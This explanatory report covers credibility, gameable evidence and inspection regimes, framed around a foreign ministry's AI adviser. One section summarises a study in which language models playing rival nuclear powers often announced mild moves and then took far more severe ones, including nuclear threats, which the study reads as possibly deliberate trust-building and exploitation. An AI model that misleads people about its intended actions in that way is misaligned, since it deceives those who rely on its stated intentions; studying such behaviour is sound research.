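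Other researchers have found evidence consistent with audience costs, some of it from surveys that measure how voters would react to a leader who backs down. Sawada and colleagues accept that evidence but think there is less evidence that the costs are typically large enough to commit a leader. A survey can detect a penalty that is far too small to do so. In their deterrence example, separating resolved from unresolved leaders required an audience cost of 12. Even if a researcher proved that voters impose a cost of 3, an unresolved leader would still find it worthwhile to bluff.

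Defenders of the theory can reply that the absence of punished leaders proves little. If audience costs are large enough to stop unresolved leaders from making threats, the leaders who do make threats carry them out, and voters have nobody to punish. But the mechanism also requires adversaries to notice the cost and take it into account. Their deliberations should show this, and the sceptics' case studies give little evidence of it.

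Quek offers a different defence, that real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to expand US forces, started a civil defence programme and planned fallout shelters. The political scientist Robert Jervis judged that such moves cost little and had little military value, yet they went further than the Soviet leader Khrushchev had expected. Quek argues that they also involved reducible costs, which could add credibility even though the sunk and audience costs were small. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Almost any government action involves some mixture of the four costs, so a researcher who finds no sign of one can always attribute the signal's credibility to another.

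Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, makes a more radical objection, based mainly on the major crises of the Cold War. He argues that states avoid tying their hands whenever they can. A government that has made retreat impossible may be dragged into the wrong war, and in the nuclear age no gain in credibility is worth that risk. Governments therefore make flexible commitments that leave them a way out. Reiter applies this argument to alliance treaties, public promises to use force, brinkmanship and supposedly mad leaders, all of which the economist Thomas Schelling and others had described as ways to tie one's hands.

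Even if Reiter is right, tying hands might still work for a state willing to do it. Governments could be avoiding rigid commitments because those commitments would bind them, and they may worry more than the leaders in Fearon's model about the added risk of war.

An adviser should therefore infer little from a partner's refusal to make a rigid commitment. Suppose one reliable partner in ten would accept an inescapable penalty clause, compared with one opportunist in twenty. A ministry that begins at even odds should raise its probability that the partner is reliable to about 67 per cent if the partner accepts the clause, and lower it only to about 49 per cent if the partner refuses. The adviser also should not count every signed treaty as an acceptance, because the partner may have negotiated the way out that Reiter describes.

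Tripwire forces show how hard it is to learn from history whether a signal worked. A tripwire is a contingent of troops too small to stop an invasion, stationed abroad so that their deaths would push their government into the war. The small US garrison in West Berlin influenced Schelling, and the Soviet Union never attacked it. But Soviet leaders may not have wanted to attack, or may have feared a nuclear war whether or not American troops died in the attack. Reiter thinks scholars have misdescribed the role of tripwires, among other devices.

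Researchers can study many cases at once, but governments choose which allies to reinforce. *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) examines tied hands and sunk costs in extended nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear power promises to protect another state. Quek cites it among several articles whose combined evidence on costly signals is mixed.

Such data could mislead an adviser. Suppose a protector has some allies with a 20 per cent chance of being attacked over a decade and others with a 4 per cent chance. A garrison halves the risk, and the protector sends garrisons only to the higher-risk allies. The record will show attacks on 10 per cent of the allies with garrisons and 4 per cent of those without. An adviser that learned from the raw record would conclude that garrisons more than double the danger. To correct for this, it would need a measure of how threatened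 each ally was beforehand, which governments judge using secret information.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions were ordered from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number for analysis, up to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions.

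Announcements were free, so this tested cheap talk backed by reputation. Each model could see what its opponent had announced and done over the previous five turns. It also received a longer-lasting reminder of any time the opponent had gone far beyond its stated intention.

The table compares how often each model's actions matched its announcements with how credible its opponents judged it. Payne counts an action as matching if it came within 50 points of the announcement. Opponents rated whether the model's recent actions had matched its announcements and whether it followed through on its larger objectives (Payne calls this resolve).

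| Model | Actions that matched | Recent signals: highly credible | Recent signals: not credible | Resolve: highly credible | Resolve: not credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 51% | 8% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 52% | 9% | 51% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 21% | 26% | 20% |

The ratings follow the match rates closely, so the opponents were evidently tracking consistency. But Claude's overall match rate of 72 per cent comes mostly from turns on which little was at stake. When Claude took actions below 200 on the ladder, they matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500, which includes the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, only 27 per cent matched and 70 per cent went further than announced. Above 500, 40 per cent matched and 60 per cent went further. These percentages fit the overall rate only if roughly three quarters of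 Claude's turns were at the lowest level. At the two higher levels combined, its actions matched its announcements about a third of the time.

Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust when the stakes are low and exploiting it when they are high. He notes that opponents failed to adapt even though the pattern was visible in their records. But the numbers don't establish that Claude planned it. Claude explained one of its large jumps by citing a catastrophic military position, and a player that had meant its earlier announcements and then started losing could equally have given that reason.

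Payne's breakdown also groups turns by the action Claude took, and the most severe actions are the most likely to exceed what it had announced. But an opponent needs to know how often a severe action follows a mild announcement. Across all turns, Claude went well beyond its announcement only 18 per cent of the time, so opponents who trusted it were usually right, but they were wrong on the turns that did the most damage. In one game against GPT-5.2, Claude announced nuclear posturing (175) and then issued a strategic nuclear threat (850).

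GPT-5.2 misled its opponents in a different way. On turn 18 of a 20-turn game against Gemini, it announced a nuclear escalation (350) but chose a conventional operation (80). Gemini cited GPT-5.2's pattern of announcing more than it carried out and predicted an all-out conventional mobilisation on turn 19. Instead, GPT-5.2 announced and chose an expanded nuclear campaign (725), which the game's random accident rule then turned into full strategic war.

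Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint, but its announcement on the decisive turn matched its choice. Gemini may not have seen this warning before choosing its own move. Payne writes in one passage that a model sees its opponent's announcement only on the following turn, but in another he treats announcements as communication within the turn. If the first description is correct, no announcement could deceive an opponent about the move it accompanied, and the record of earlier turns misled Gemini.

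An approaching deadline seems to have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything its opponents did. In games with no stated deadline, its actions averaged 78 on the ladder, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, its average rose to 200, and GPT-5.2 won six of eight games. The games with deadlines also used different crises, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. The 21 games are also too few for firm conclusions about any of the models, and he expected them to be replaced soon by newer versions, which may behave differently.

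Actions in the game were costly signals in a way that announcements were not, because fighting wore down a player's forces and nuclear moves risked accidental escalation. But they seldom made opponents retreat. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18 per cent of those that reached tactical nuclear use. To tell whether the threats helped, one would have to compare these rates with how often opponents de-escalated after milder moves in equally tense situations.

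A foreign ministry's adviser might well score partners on how consistently they have kept their word, and Payne's games suggest several ways this could go wrong. Consistency measures predictability, not goodwill. In the open-ended games, opponents found GPT-5.2 highly credible because it reliably announced restraint and then showed it, and they took advantage of this. A partner that promises little and delivers exactly that would get a perfect score without being much use in a war.

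The score also depends on how the adviser counts promises of different sizes. Suppose a partner keeps nineteen promises that cost it 1 each and breaks a twentieth that would have cost it 50. It has kept 95 per cent of its promises by number but only 28 per cent by cost. But weighting by cost corrects the score only after the breach. Until then, the partner had a perfect record by either measure, built at a total cost of 19. Building that record is worthwhile for an opportunist who gains more than 19 from being trusted with the twentieth promise.

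An adviser could instead keep separate records for small and large promises, and report that it has no evidence about the large ones until the partner has faced one. The ministry could make this easier by releasing market access in equal portions, so that every stage tests the partner at similar stakes. The last portion is still different, because a partner that cheats on it has no later portion to lose. GPT-5.2's behaviour near deadlines is a reason to hold the partner's deposit until after that stage, however good the partner's record.

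## How much weight should the objective give to evidence that can be partly faked?

Most of the evidence a ministry can gather about a partner is harder to fake than an empty promise but easier to fake than a deposit in a neutral bank. A partner can inflate its trade figures or its record of kept promises, but only to a limited extent, and doing so takes some resources. If developers threw out every measure that a partner could influence, the adviser would have little evidence left. Developers therefore have to decide how strongly the adviser's recommendations should respond to each measure.

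### A model of padded scores

Frankel and Kartik (2021) analyse this choice with a simple model in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In the ministry's case, let η be the partner's true conduct, meaning the score it would get if nobody rewarded the score, and let x be the score the ministry sees. The adviser recommends an access level of y = βx + β₀, where β is the weight on the score and β₀ is a constant. The ministry wants access to match conduct, so its loss is (y − η)².

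A partner can pad its score by an amount b at a cost of b²/(2mγ), so each extra unit costs more than the last. Each unit also brings it β more access. The partner stops padding when the next unit would cost more than that, at b = mβγ, and the ministry sees

x = η + mβγ.

Here γ is the partner's gaming ability, which is higher for partners that can pad easily, and m is the manipulability of the measure, which is the same for all partners. Higher stakes have the same effect as a higher m. If access becomes twice as valuable to every partner, they all pad twice as much.

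Partners differ in gaming ability, so a high score may come from good conduct or from skilful gaming, and the adviser can correct only for the average effect of gaming. If all partners had the same ability, the adviser could subtract the same amount from every score and recover η exactly. Spence's employer could sort workers perfectly because the more productive ones always had lower education costs, whereas here a partner who behaves worse may be better at gaming.

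Frankel and Kartik split the expected loss into two parts. Writing η̂ for the best linear estimate of η from the score,

E[(y − η)²] = E[(η̂ − η)²] + E[(y − η̂)²].

The first part is lost information, the error that remains even if the adviser interprets the score as well as it can. The second is misallocation, the error from giving more or less access than that interpretation supports.

Suppose η and γ are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, m is 1, and β₀ corrects for average padding. The total loss is then (1 − β)² + m²β⁴, which the table breaks down for four weights.

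| Weight on the score | Lost information | Misallocation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A weight of 1 would be correct if nobody padded, and developers would choose it if they used data from before the scheme began. Once partners respond, the loss is 1.00, so the ministry does no better than it would by ignoring the score and giving every partner the same access.

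A weight of 0.68 is exactly what the padded data support, so it causes no misallocation. The ministry can still do better by committing in advance to 0.59. A small cut from 0.68 causes almost no misallocation, because the loss from misallocation is at its minimum there, but it reduces the reward for padding and makes the scores more informative.

The best weight depends on how easy the measure is to fake. If m is 0.3, the best weight is 0.88 and the loss is 0.07. If m is 2, perhaps because the ministry has doubled the concession, the best weight falls to 0.42 and the loss rises to 0.46. As with the threshold for joint patrols, what the adviser learned from small concessions doesn't apply to large ones.

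These figures assume that good and bad partners are equally good at gaming. But an opportunist may well be both a worse partner and more inclined to game the evidence, and Frankel and Kartik show that this can push the best weight above 1. With a correlation of −0.8 between partner quality and gaming, and m at 0.3, the best weight is about 1.1. Bad partners' padding then narrows the gap between their scores and good partners' scores, so the adviser has to amplify the difference that remains.

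### What happens if developers keep refitting

Developers often deal with changing behaviour by retraining a model on recent data. Suppose the ministry eventually learns how each partner really behaved and uses this to refit the weight. In the worked case, the weight starts at 1, and refitting it on the padded data lowers it to 0.5. Partners then pad less, so the next refit raises it to 0.8. Later refits give 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight gradually settles at 0.68. Each refit is the best response to the data available at the time, but the final weight gives a higher loss than a fixed weight of 0.59 would. An adviser retrained every quarter would reach 0.68 without anyone having chosen it.

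The difference is modest in this case and almost disappears when evidence is hard to fake. With m at 0.3, refitting settles at a weight of 0.93, and its loss is only about 5 per cent above the minimum. But if m is above 2, refitting never settles. With m at 3, the weight eventually alternates between about 0.87, where the loss is 5.2, and about 0.13, where it is 0.76. A fixed weight of one third would give a loss of 0.56.

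*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports the same kind of cycle in a simulation with three proxies, where the most predictive proxy was the easiest to fake. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on the training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. The first refit put almost no weight on the gamed proxy, which reduced the error to 1,491, but the second restored nearly the original rule. After a thousand refits, the error was still swinging between about 1,100 and 8,400.

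A rule that anticipated the gaming had an error of 6.9 in use. Its error on the training data was 7.3, far worse than the regression's 0.25, so developers who compared the two on past data would have wrongly picked the regression. Björkegren and colleagues chose these settings to show that manipulation can do great damage, so the simulation doesn't indicate how often such damage occurs.

Refitting works better if developers keep all the old data. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) simulated this with slightly different settings in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the paper. The error fell to 8.4 by the second refit and 2.1 by the hundredth, compared with 1.9 for the rule that anticipated gaming. A ministry that refitted once a quarter would need 25 years to reach the hundredth refit.

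A fixed weight also helps only if partners respond to this ministry's choices. If ten governments rewarded the same public index, one government cutting its weight would do little to reduce the incentive to pad the index. Frankel and Kartik make this point about banks and colleges. Each institution does best by taking the data as given, so a competitive market ends up at the refitting weight unless a regulator or a collective agreement changes it.

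### Yes-or-no decisions and several proxies

Many recommendations, such as whether to renew a treaty, have only two possible answers. When those being judged can change the evidence about themselves, computer scientists call the problem strategic classification. In the version that Moritz Hardt and colleagues analysed in 2016, the decision-maker announces a rule, and each applicant then changes its observable features if a favourable decision is worth more to it than the money or effort the change would take.

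Suppose partners with a true score of at least 5 deserve renewal, renewal is worth 10 to every partner, and each unit of padding costs 5. No partner will add more than two units, so the ministry can set the pass mark at 7, which every deserving partner can reach and no other partner will. But a partner with a true score of 5 then has to spend 10 on padding to get the renewal it already deserved.

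Unequal gaming ability also undermines this solution. If some partners can add four units to their score for the same money that adds one unit for others, a skilled gamer with a true score of 3 will pass while an unskilled partner with 5.5 fails. Moving the pass mark only changes which mistakes the ministry makes. Hardt and colleagues also found that designing a near-optimal rule is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time, but efficient methods exist for some kinds of cost, including the quadratic costs used here.

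With several proxies, the adviser must divide the weight among them. The economist Ian Ball extended Frankel and Kartik's approach to this case, letting agents differ in their natural level and gaming ability on every proxy. Frankel and Kartik report that, under certain conditions, Ball's best fixed rule responds less to every proxy than the refitted rule does. They expect the reduction to be larger for proxies that are easier to manipulate. For example, if the length of a borrower's credit history is harder to change than current borrowing, credit scores should give relatively more weight to the length of the history and less to current borrowing.

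Suppose two proxies would both match true conduct if nobody gamed them. The first, such as a count of summits, has m = 1, and the second, such as months of joint patrols, has m = 0.3. If skill at gaming one is unrelated to skill at gaming the other, the best weights are about 0.29 and 0.66, and the loss is 0.03. Using the patrols alone gave a loss of 0.07, so the summits are worth including even though they are much easier to fake. Splitting the weight reduces the reward for padding either measure.

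The gain is smaller if the same partners are good at gaming both. When the two skills are perfectly correlated, the best weights are 0.21 and 0.71, and the loss is 0.04. Either way, the adviser does better with a little of the weaker evidence than with none. Björkegren and colleagues criticise the common practice of treating each measure as either impossible to manipulate or open to manipulation by anyone, since people can manipulate most behaviour at some cost.

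### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested these ideas on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya use phone records to decide who gets a small loan, and some borrowers have learned to game the lenders' formulas. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what it inferred about them.

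In the first weeks, the researchers paid participants a flat amount to see how they normally behaved. They then offered randomly chosen rewards for single actions, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The size of the response showed how easy each action was to fake. The researchers estimated that a reward of one cent per action would produce about 29 extra outgoing texts a week but only two extra outgoing calls. The estimates for individual actions were often imprecise, but people differed more in how much they faked the actions that were easier to fake on average. In Frankel and Kartik's model, this variation is the reason faking makes an action less informative.

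The final stage offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner. LASSO, a standard method that keeps only the most predictive measures, produced one set of rules. The other set came from a "strategy-robust" method, which predicted how people would respond to each possible rule and chose the one that would work best after they responded. The standard rule for income added 0.63 cents per outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 cents per outgoing text. The robust rule cut the weight on calls by 13 per cent, to 0.54 cents, and the weight on texts by 73 per cent, to 0.11 cents. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to fake.

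The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two rules and told only some of them the formula. The table shows the typical gap between what people received under a rule and what they should have received, given their real characteristics. It combines the results for income, intelligence and the other characteristics tested.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from normal behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
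| Used, with the formula undisclosed | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Used, with the formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule did 8 cents worse than the standard rule when nobody had a reason to game it, and 51 cents better when everybody knew how to. Compared with the undisclosed standard rule, error was 23 per cent higher for the disclosed standard rule and 9.3 per cent higher for the disclosed robust rule. The 7-cent difference between the two undisclosed rules could be due to chance. The difference between the disclosed rules for income alone, $3.68 against $3.48, could also be due to chance, and it rests on fewer than a hundred weekly observations for each rule.

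This is good evidence that anticipating gaming can improve a rule in practice. The model's prediction of $4.02 for the robust rule's disclosed error was close, but its prediction of $7.78 for the standard rule greatly overestimated the damage from gaming. The phone data were also weak evidence to begin with, explaining only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence. Participants were competing for a few dollars a week, whereas a government seeking market access could employ a department to study the formula.

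### Estimating how easily a partner can fake

To choose the right weight, developers need to know m and how much gaming ability varies. The Kenyan team measured people's responses to thousands of small random rewards, but a ministry would struggle to run a similar experiment by paying randomly chosen governments to hold summits. It may also have only thirty partners, each of which games in its own way.

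Expert judgement is one substitute for experimental estimates. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by their predictions were generally too low, but they had a correlation of 0.75 with the experimental estimates, so the predictions ranked actions fairly well.

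In the online appendix to the latest version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) calculate what would happen if developers relied on costs estimated from surveys. The survey answers implied that an outgoing call was about 1.4 times as costly to fake as an outgoing text, but the ratio in the experiment was about 14. With the rules disclosed, the survey-based rule for income would still achieve about four fifths of the predicted improvement over the standard rule, but the one for intelligence would achieve none. Nobody deployed the survey-based rules, so these are predictions from the same model that overestimated gaming.

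Rough estimates of m may be enough to avoid the worst mistakes. In the worked case with one proxy, a ministry that thought m was 0.5 when it was 1 would choose a weight of 0.77 and have a loss of 0.41. If it thought m was 2, it would choose 0.42 and have a loss of 0.37. Both losses are higher than the minimum of 0.29 but far lower than the loss of 1.00 from assuming nobody games.

The estimates can also go out of date. A partner that employs better lobbyists or finds a cheaper way to stage a summit has raised its γ, and if every partner does the same, m goes up. The ministry then needs a new weight, so even a rule fixed in advance has to be revised. When developers revise it, they should estimate how partners would respond to each possible weight and choose the one that works best given those responses, instead of adopting whichever weight fits last quarter's scores.

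### The temptation to override the rule

A weight of 0.59 looks too low once the scores come in, because partners pad less under this rule and the resulting data support a weight of 0.74. A partner that scores two points above average gets 1.18 points more access than average, while the best estimate of its conduct would justify 1.48. If its ambassador complains that the ministry is undervaluing a good ally, the ministry's own analysts will have to agree.

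Giving in would at first lower the loss from 0.29 to 0.26, while partners still behaved as they had under the old rule. The loss would then rise to 0.37 once they started padding more. By then, the official who made the change might have moved to another post. Routine retraining can have the same result without political pressure because, as Björkegren and colleagues point out, a standard method trained on data from a robust rule may learn a different rule.

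Someone therefore has to be able to hold the ministry to its rule, for example through a law or published procedure that requires a fresh estimate of gaming before the ministry changes any weight. Even this may not be enough, because an adviser only recommends. Ball's main case is an intermediary that can commit to a way of calculating a score but can't control what the recipient does with it. If the score uses only one proxy and officials know that the adviser has shrunk it, they can scale it back up, and partners will pad accordingly. Such an adviser has to reduce gaming through the relative weights it gives to different proxies, which officials can't undo if they see only the total.

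### When the response is real improvement

So far, everything a partner does to raise its score has been worthless to the ministry. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out productive responses, such as studying for a test and learning the subject as a result. Similarly, a partner state that stockpiles shells purely to impress the ministry still has shells that would be useful in a war.

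Such responses justify a higher weight. Suppose half of every unit a partner adds to its score is real improvement and the rest is padding. With m at 1, the best weight rises from 0.59 to 0.78, and the loss falls from 0.29 to 0.10. If the whole increase were real, the best weight would be 1 and the loss would be zero. These figures measure only how well access matches conduct. If the ministry also values the extra shells for their own sake, it has another reason to reward them. Frankel and Kartik note that a decision-maker who wants to encourage the measured action will choose a higher weight than accuracy alone would justify, and that this could reverse their main result. A decision-maker who cares about the effort people waste on gaming will choose a lower weight.

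The ability to raise a score quickly can also be valuable in itself. A partner that can double its munitions output when offered better market access may be able to do the same in an emergency. Frankel and Kartik consider a decision-maker who cares about a mixture of natural conduct and gaming ability. When m is 1 and the two are uncorrelated, the best weight is higher than the refitting weight if gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of the mixture.

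Developers therefore need to know what a partner would do to raise each proxy, as well as how much it would cost. Summits and munitions stocks might be equally expensive to increase, but only the stocks would make the partner a more useful ally. The ministry could check this by seeing whether partners whose scores rose after a reward also improved on something the reward didn't cover, such as how quickly their forces deployed in a joint exercise. If deployment times stayed the same, the partners had probably raised their scores without becoming more useful allies.

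## What can inspections and other verification establish?

Suppose a foreign ministry's partner has pledged to keep an agreed number of shells in ten depots in return for market access. The ministry can count the shells if the partner opens the depots. It could wait for the partner to offer proof. It could also negotiate a verification regime, which is a set of agreed rules, inspections and instruments for checking the other side's claims.

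### Voluntary proof

Suppose an outside auditor will certify the partner's stock free of charge and the partner can't forge the certificate. The ministry thinks the partner is equally likely to have met any share of its pledge from 0 to 100 per cent. If the partner shows nothing, the ministry's first estimate is 50 per cent. But any partner above 50 would do better to show its certificate, so the silent ones must be at 50 or below, and the estimate falls to 25. Partners between 25 and 50 now have a reason to show theirs, which lowers the estimate again. This continues until only a partner with empty depots has nothing to gain from disclosure.

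When senders can prove their claims, those with good evidence show it, and receivers treat silence as a bad sign. This pushes senders with weaker evidence to disclose it too, a process economists call unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, using the example of sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. Unlike a costly signal, the proof doesn't have to cost the sender anything, because an opportunist with empty depots can't get a certificate showing that they are full.

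The argument fails if some partners have no certificate to show. Suppose one partner in four has no usable records, regardless of its stock, and the ministry can't tell which partners these are. A partner may then be silent only because it has no records, so the unravelling stops at 33 per cent. Partners that have met less than a third of their pledge stay silent, and the ministry treats them as if they had met a third. A partner with full depots but no records gets the same low estimate. Even if only one partner in 25 lacks records, the estimate after silence is 17 per cent rather than zero.

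Partners can also choose which evidence to show. Suppose a reliable partner's depots pass 90 per cent of audits and an opportunist's pass 50 per cent, and a partner hands over three clean reports. If those are the only audits done, a ministry that began at even odds should put the probability that the partner is reliable at about 85 per cent. If the partner picked the three from a set of ten, the probability is only about 51 per cent, because almost any opportunist could find three passes among ten audits. The ministry can ask for the other seven reports if it knows they exist. Otherwise, it needs inspections for which it chooses the depots and dates itself.

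An agreement can make silence more informative by removing the excuses for it. If the agreement requires a partner to keep records and admit inspectors, failing to do either is itself a breach. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that in nuclear non-proliferation, when a state refuses to cooperate, other states can presume it has broken the underlying rule.

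### How many inspections are enough?

The partner might secretly sell the shells from one depot. Let G be its gain if nobody notices, L its loss if inspectors catch it, and p the probability that they do. Cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, so it doesn't pay if

p ≥ G/(G + L).

With G at 4 and L at 16, a detection probability of 20 per cent is enough. Inspectors who visit two of the ten depots at random and without warning have exactly that chance of finding the empty one. If the partner empties two depots, the inspectors' chance of finding at least one rises to about 38 per cent.

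Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without checking everything, but only if the partner expects to be punished if caught. If powerful friends would shield the partner from punishment three times out of four, its expected loss if caught falls from 16 to 4, and the probability of detection needed to deter cheating rises to 50 per cent.

Inspections can also work without uncovering any violations. If they deter every partner from cheating, inspectors never find an empty depot, and an adviser that valued inspections by the number of violations they uncovered would recommend cancelling them.

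A dispute over the number of inspections helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks.

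Daley argues that both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not seismology. The formula for p shows why better instruments might not have ended the argument. Two governments could agree on every seismogram and still disagree about L, the cheater's loss from exposure, and so about how many inspections were needed. If there were 35 ambiguous tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose among them at random, seven inspections would find the test 20 per cent of the time and three about 9 per cent. If G is 4 and L is 16, seven inspections are just enough and three are too few. But if L is 64, a detection probability of 6 per cent is sufficient, so three inspections would do.

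They could also disagree about how hard it would be to evade detection. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed that this would be fairly easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to build the cavity and contain the blast. Each extra inspection also gave the visiting side another opportunity to spy, a drawback that the formula leaves out.

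### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 2 per cent of partners are cheating. Inspections raise an alarm for 90 per cent of the cheats. They also raise one for 5 per cent of the honest partners, perhaps because somebody miscounted. Out of 1,000 partners, 20 are cheating and 18 of those set off an alarm, as do 49 of the 980 honest ones. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27 per cent, point to a cheat.

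A clean result is much more reliable than an alarm. It lowers the probability of cheating from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. But an adviser that cut off access after every alarm would punish an honest partner almost three times out of four. An honest partner that admits inspectors every quarter for three years has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

Punishing every alarm also weakens the incentive to be honest. If false alarms give an honest partner a 5 per cent chance of losing 16, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 20 to 24 per cent.

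A second inspection helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it also has the same error rates, 87 per cent of the partners that fail both are cheating. But a second failure adds no evidence of cheating if both teams rely on the same faulty inventory.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, builds these error rates into its plans. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, since replaced, the IAEA gave 90 per cent as its "high" detection probability for nuclear accounting and 20 per cent as its "low" one. It usually set the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent or less to limit how many discrepancies inspectors would have to investigate. Inspectors first look for an innocent explanation of a discrepancy, and the agency may conclude that material is missing only if they can't resolve it.

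### Declarations, cross-checks and deadlines

Through its safeguards, the IAEA checks whether states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons are keeping their nuclear material in peaceful use. Each state declares what material it has and where. Inspectors then count and measure it, take samples, and install seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities. That is an average of about ten days per facility.

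The IAEA uses more than inspections. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes three streams of information: what the state reports, what the agency collects itself, and other material such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Analysts compare the three, so a state that falsifies its accounts has to make them agree with measurements and records that it doesn't control.

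A determined state might still try to deceive inspectors. The IAEA (2022) lists concealment methods that include tampering with cameras, installing dummy fuel assemblies, obstructing inspectors, and borrowing material from another site until the inspectors have left. The ministry's partner could use the last method by moving the same shells from depot to depot in a few lorries. To prevent this, inspectors could count the shells at all ten depots on the same day or seal each depot after counting.

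The IAEA bases the timing of its checks on how quickly a state could use diverted material. It estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components, one to three months if the material were in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium. The agency's 2001 goals were to detect a diversion within one month for fresh weapon-usable material, three months for the same material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium and other material that needs more processing. These goals apply to a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. If the ministry's partner could sell all its shells in three weeks, an annual count would be little use as a warning.

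Inspectors can't find a secret plant by counting declared material, however carefully they count. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that early safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. This helps them check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct.

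The IAEA's conclusions vary in strength. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it concluded this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. An AI adviser that recorded all 136 states as having passed would lose this distinction.

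Routine inspections cover declared sites on agreed terms and can be very thorough. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. A challenge inspection lets a party demand a visit to a place it suspects. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked at 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. They say that states have not invoked challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a great power as its patron. They suggest letting anomalies in monitoring data trigger a visit automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

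Inspectors who arrive late may find little evidence. The IAEA says that Iran tried to "sanitize" three undeclared locations before the agency could examine them. Inspectors still gathered enough evidence to conclude that the sites had been part of a secret nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. But the agency issued its full assessment in May 2025, about two decades after the programme ended, so it could not serve as a warning.

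### When inspectors lose access

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities about two weeks after that assessment, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA estimated in its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the attacks began. That could be about ten significant quantities, and the agency aimed to detect the diversion of even one within a month.

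The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that, seventeen months later, inspectors still couldn't verify where the uranium was. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that they had not returned to any of the bombed sites or seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the previous year.

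The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that it could not rule out diversion, which is different from finding that Iran had diverted anything. Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States is threatening to attack it, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Like a partner without records, Iran may have a reason other than guilt, so its refusal doesn't establish whether it diverted anything.

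An adviser therefore needs a separate category for cases that nobody could verify. Counting a missing inspection as a pass would let a partner cheat by refusing to let inspectors in, but counting every missing inspection as a violation would condemn an honest partner whose depots were too dangerous to visit. The last good inspection should also count for less as it ages, since the partner has had more time to change what the inspectors saw.

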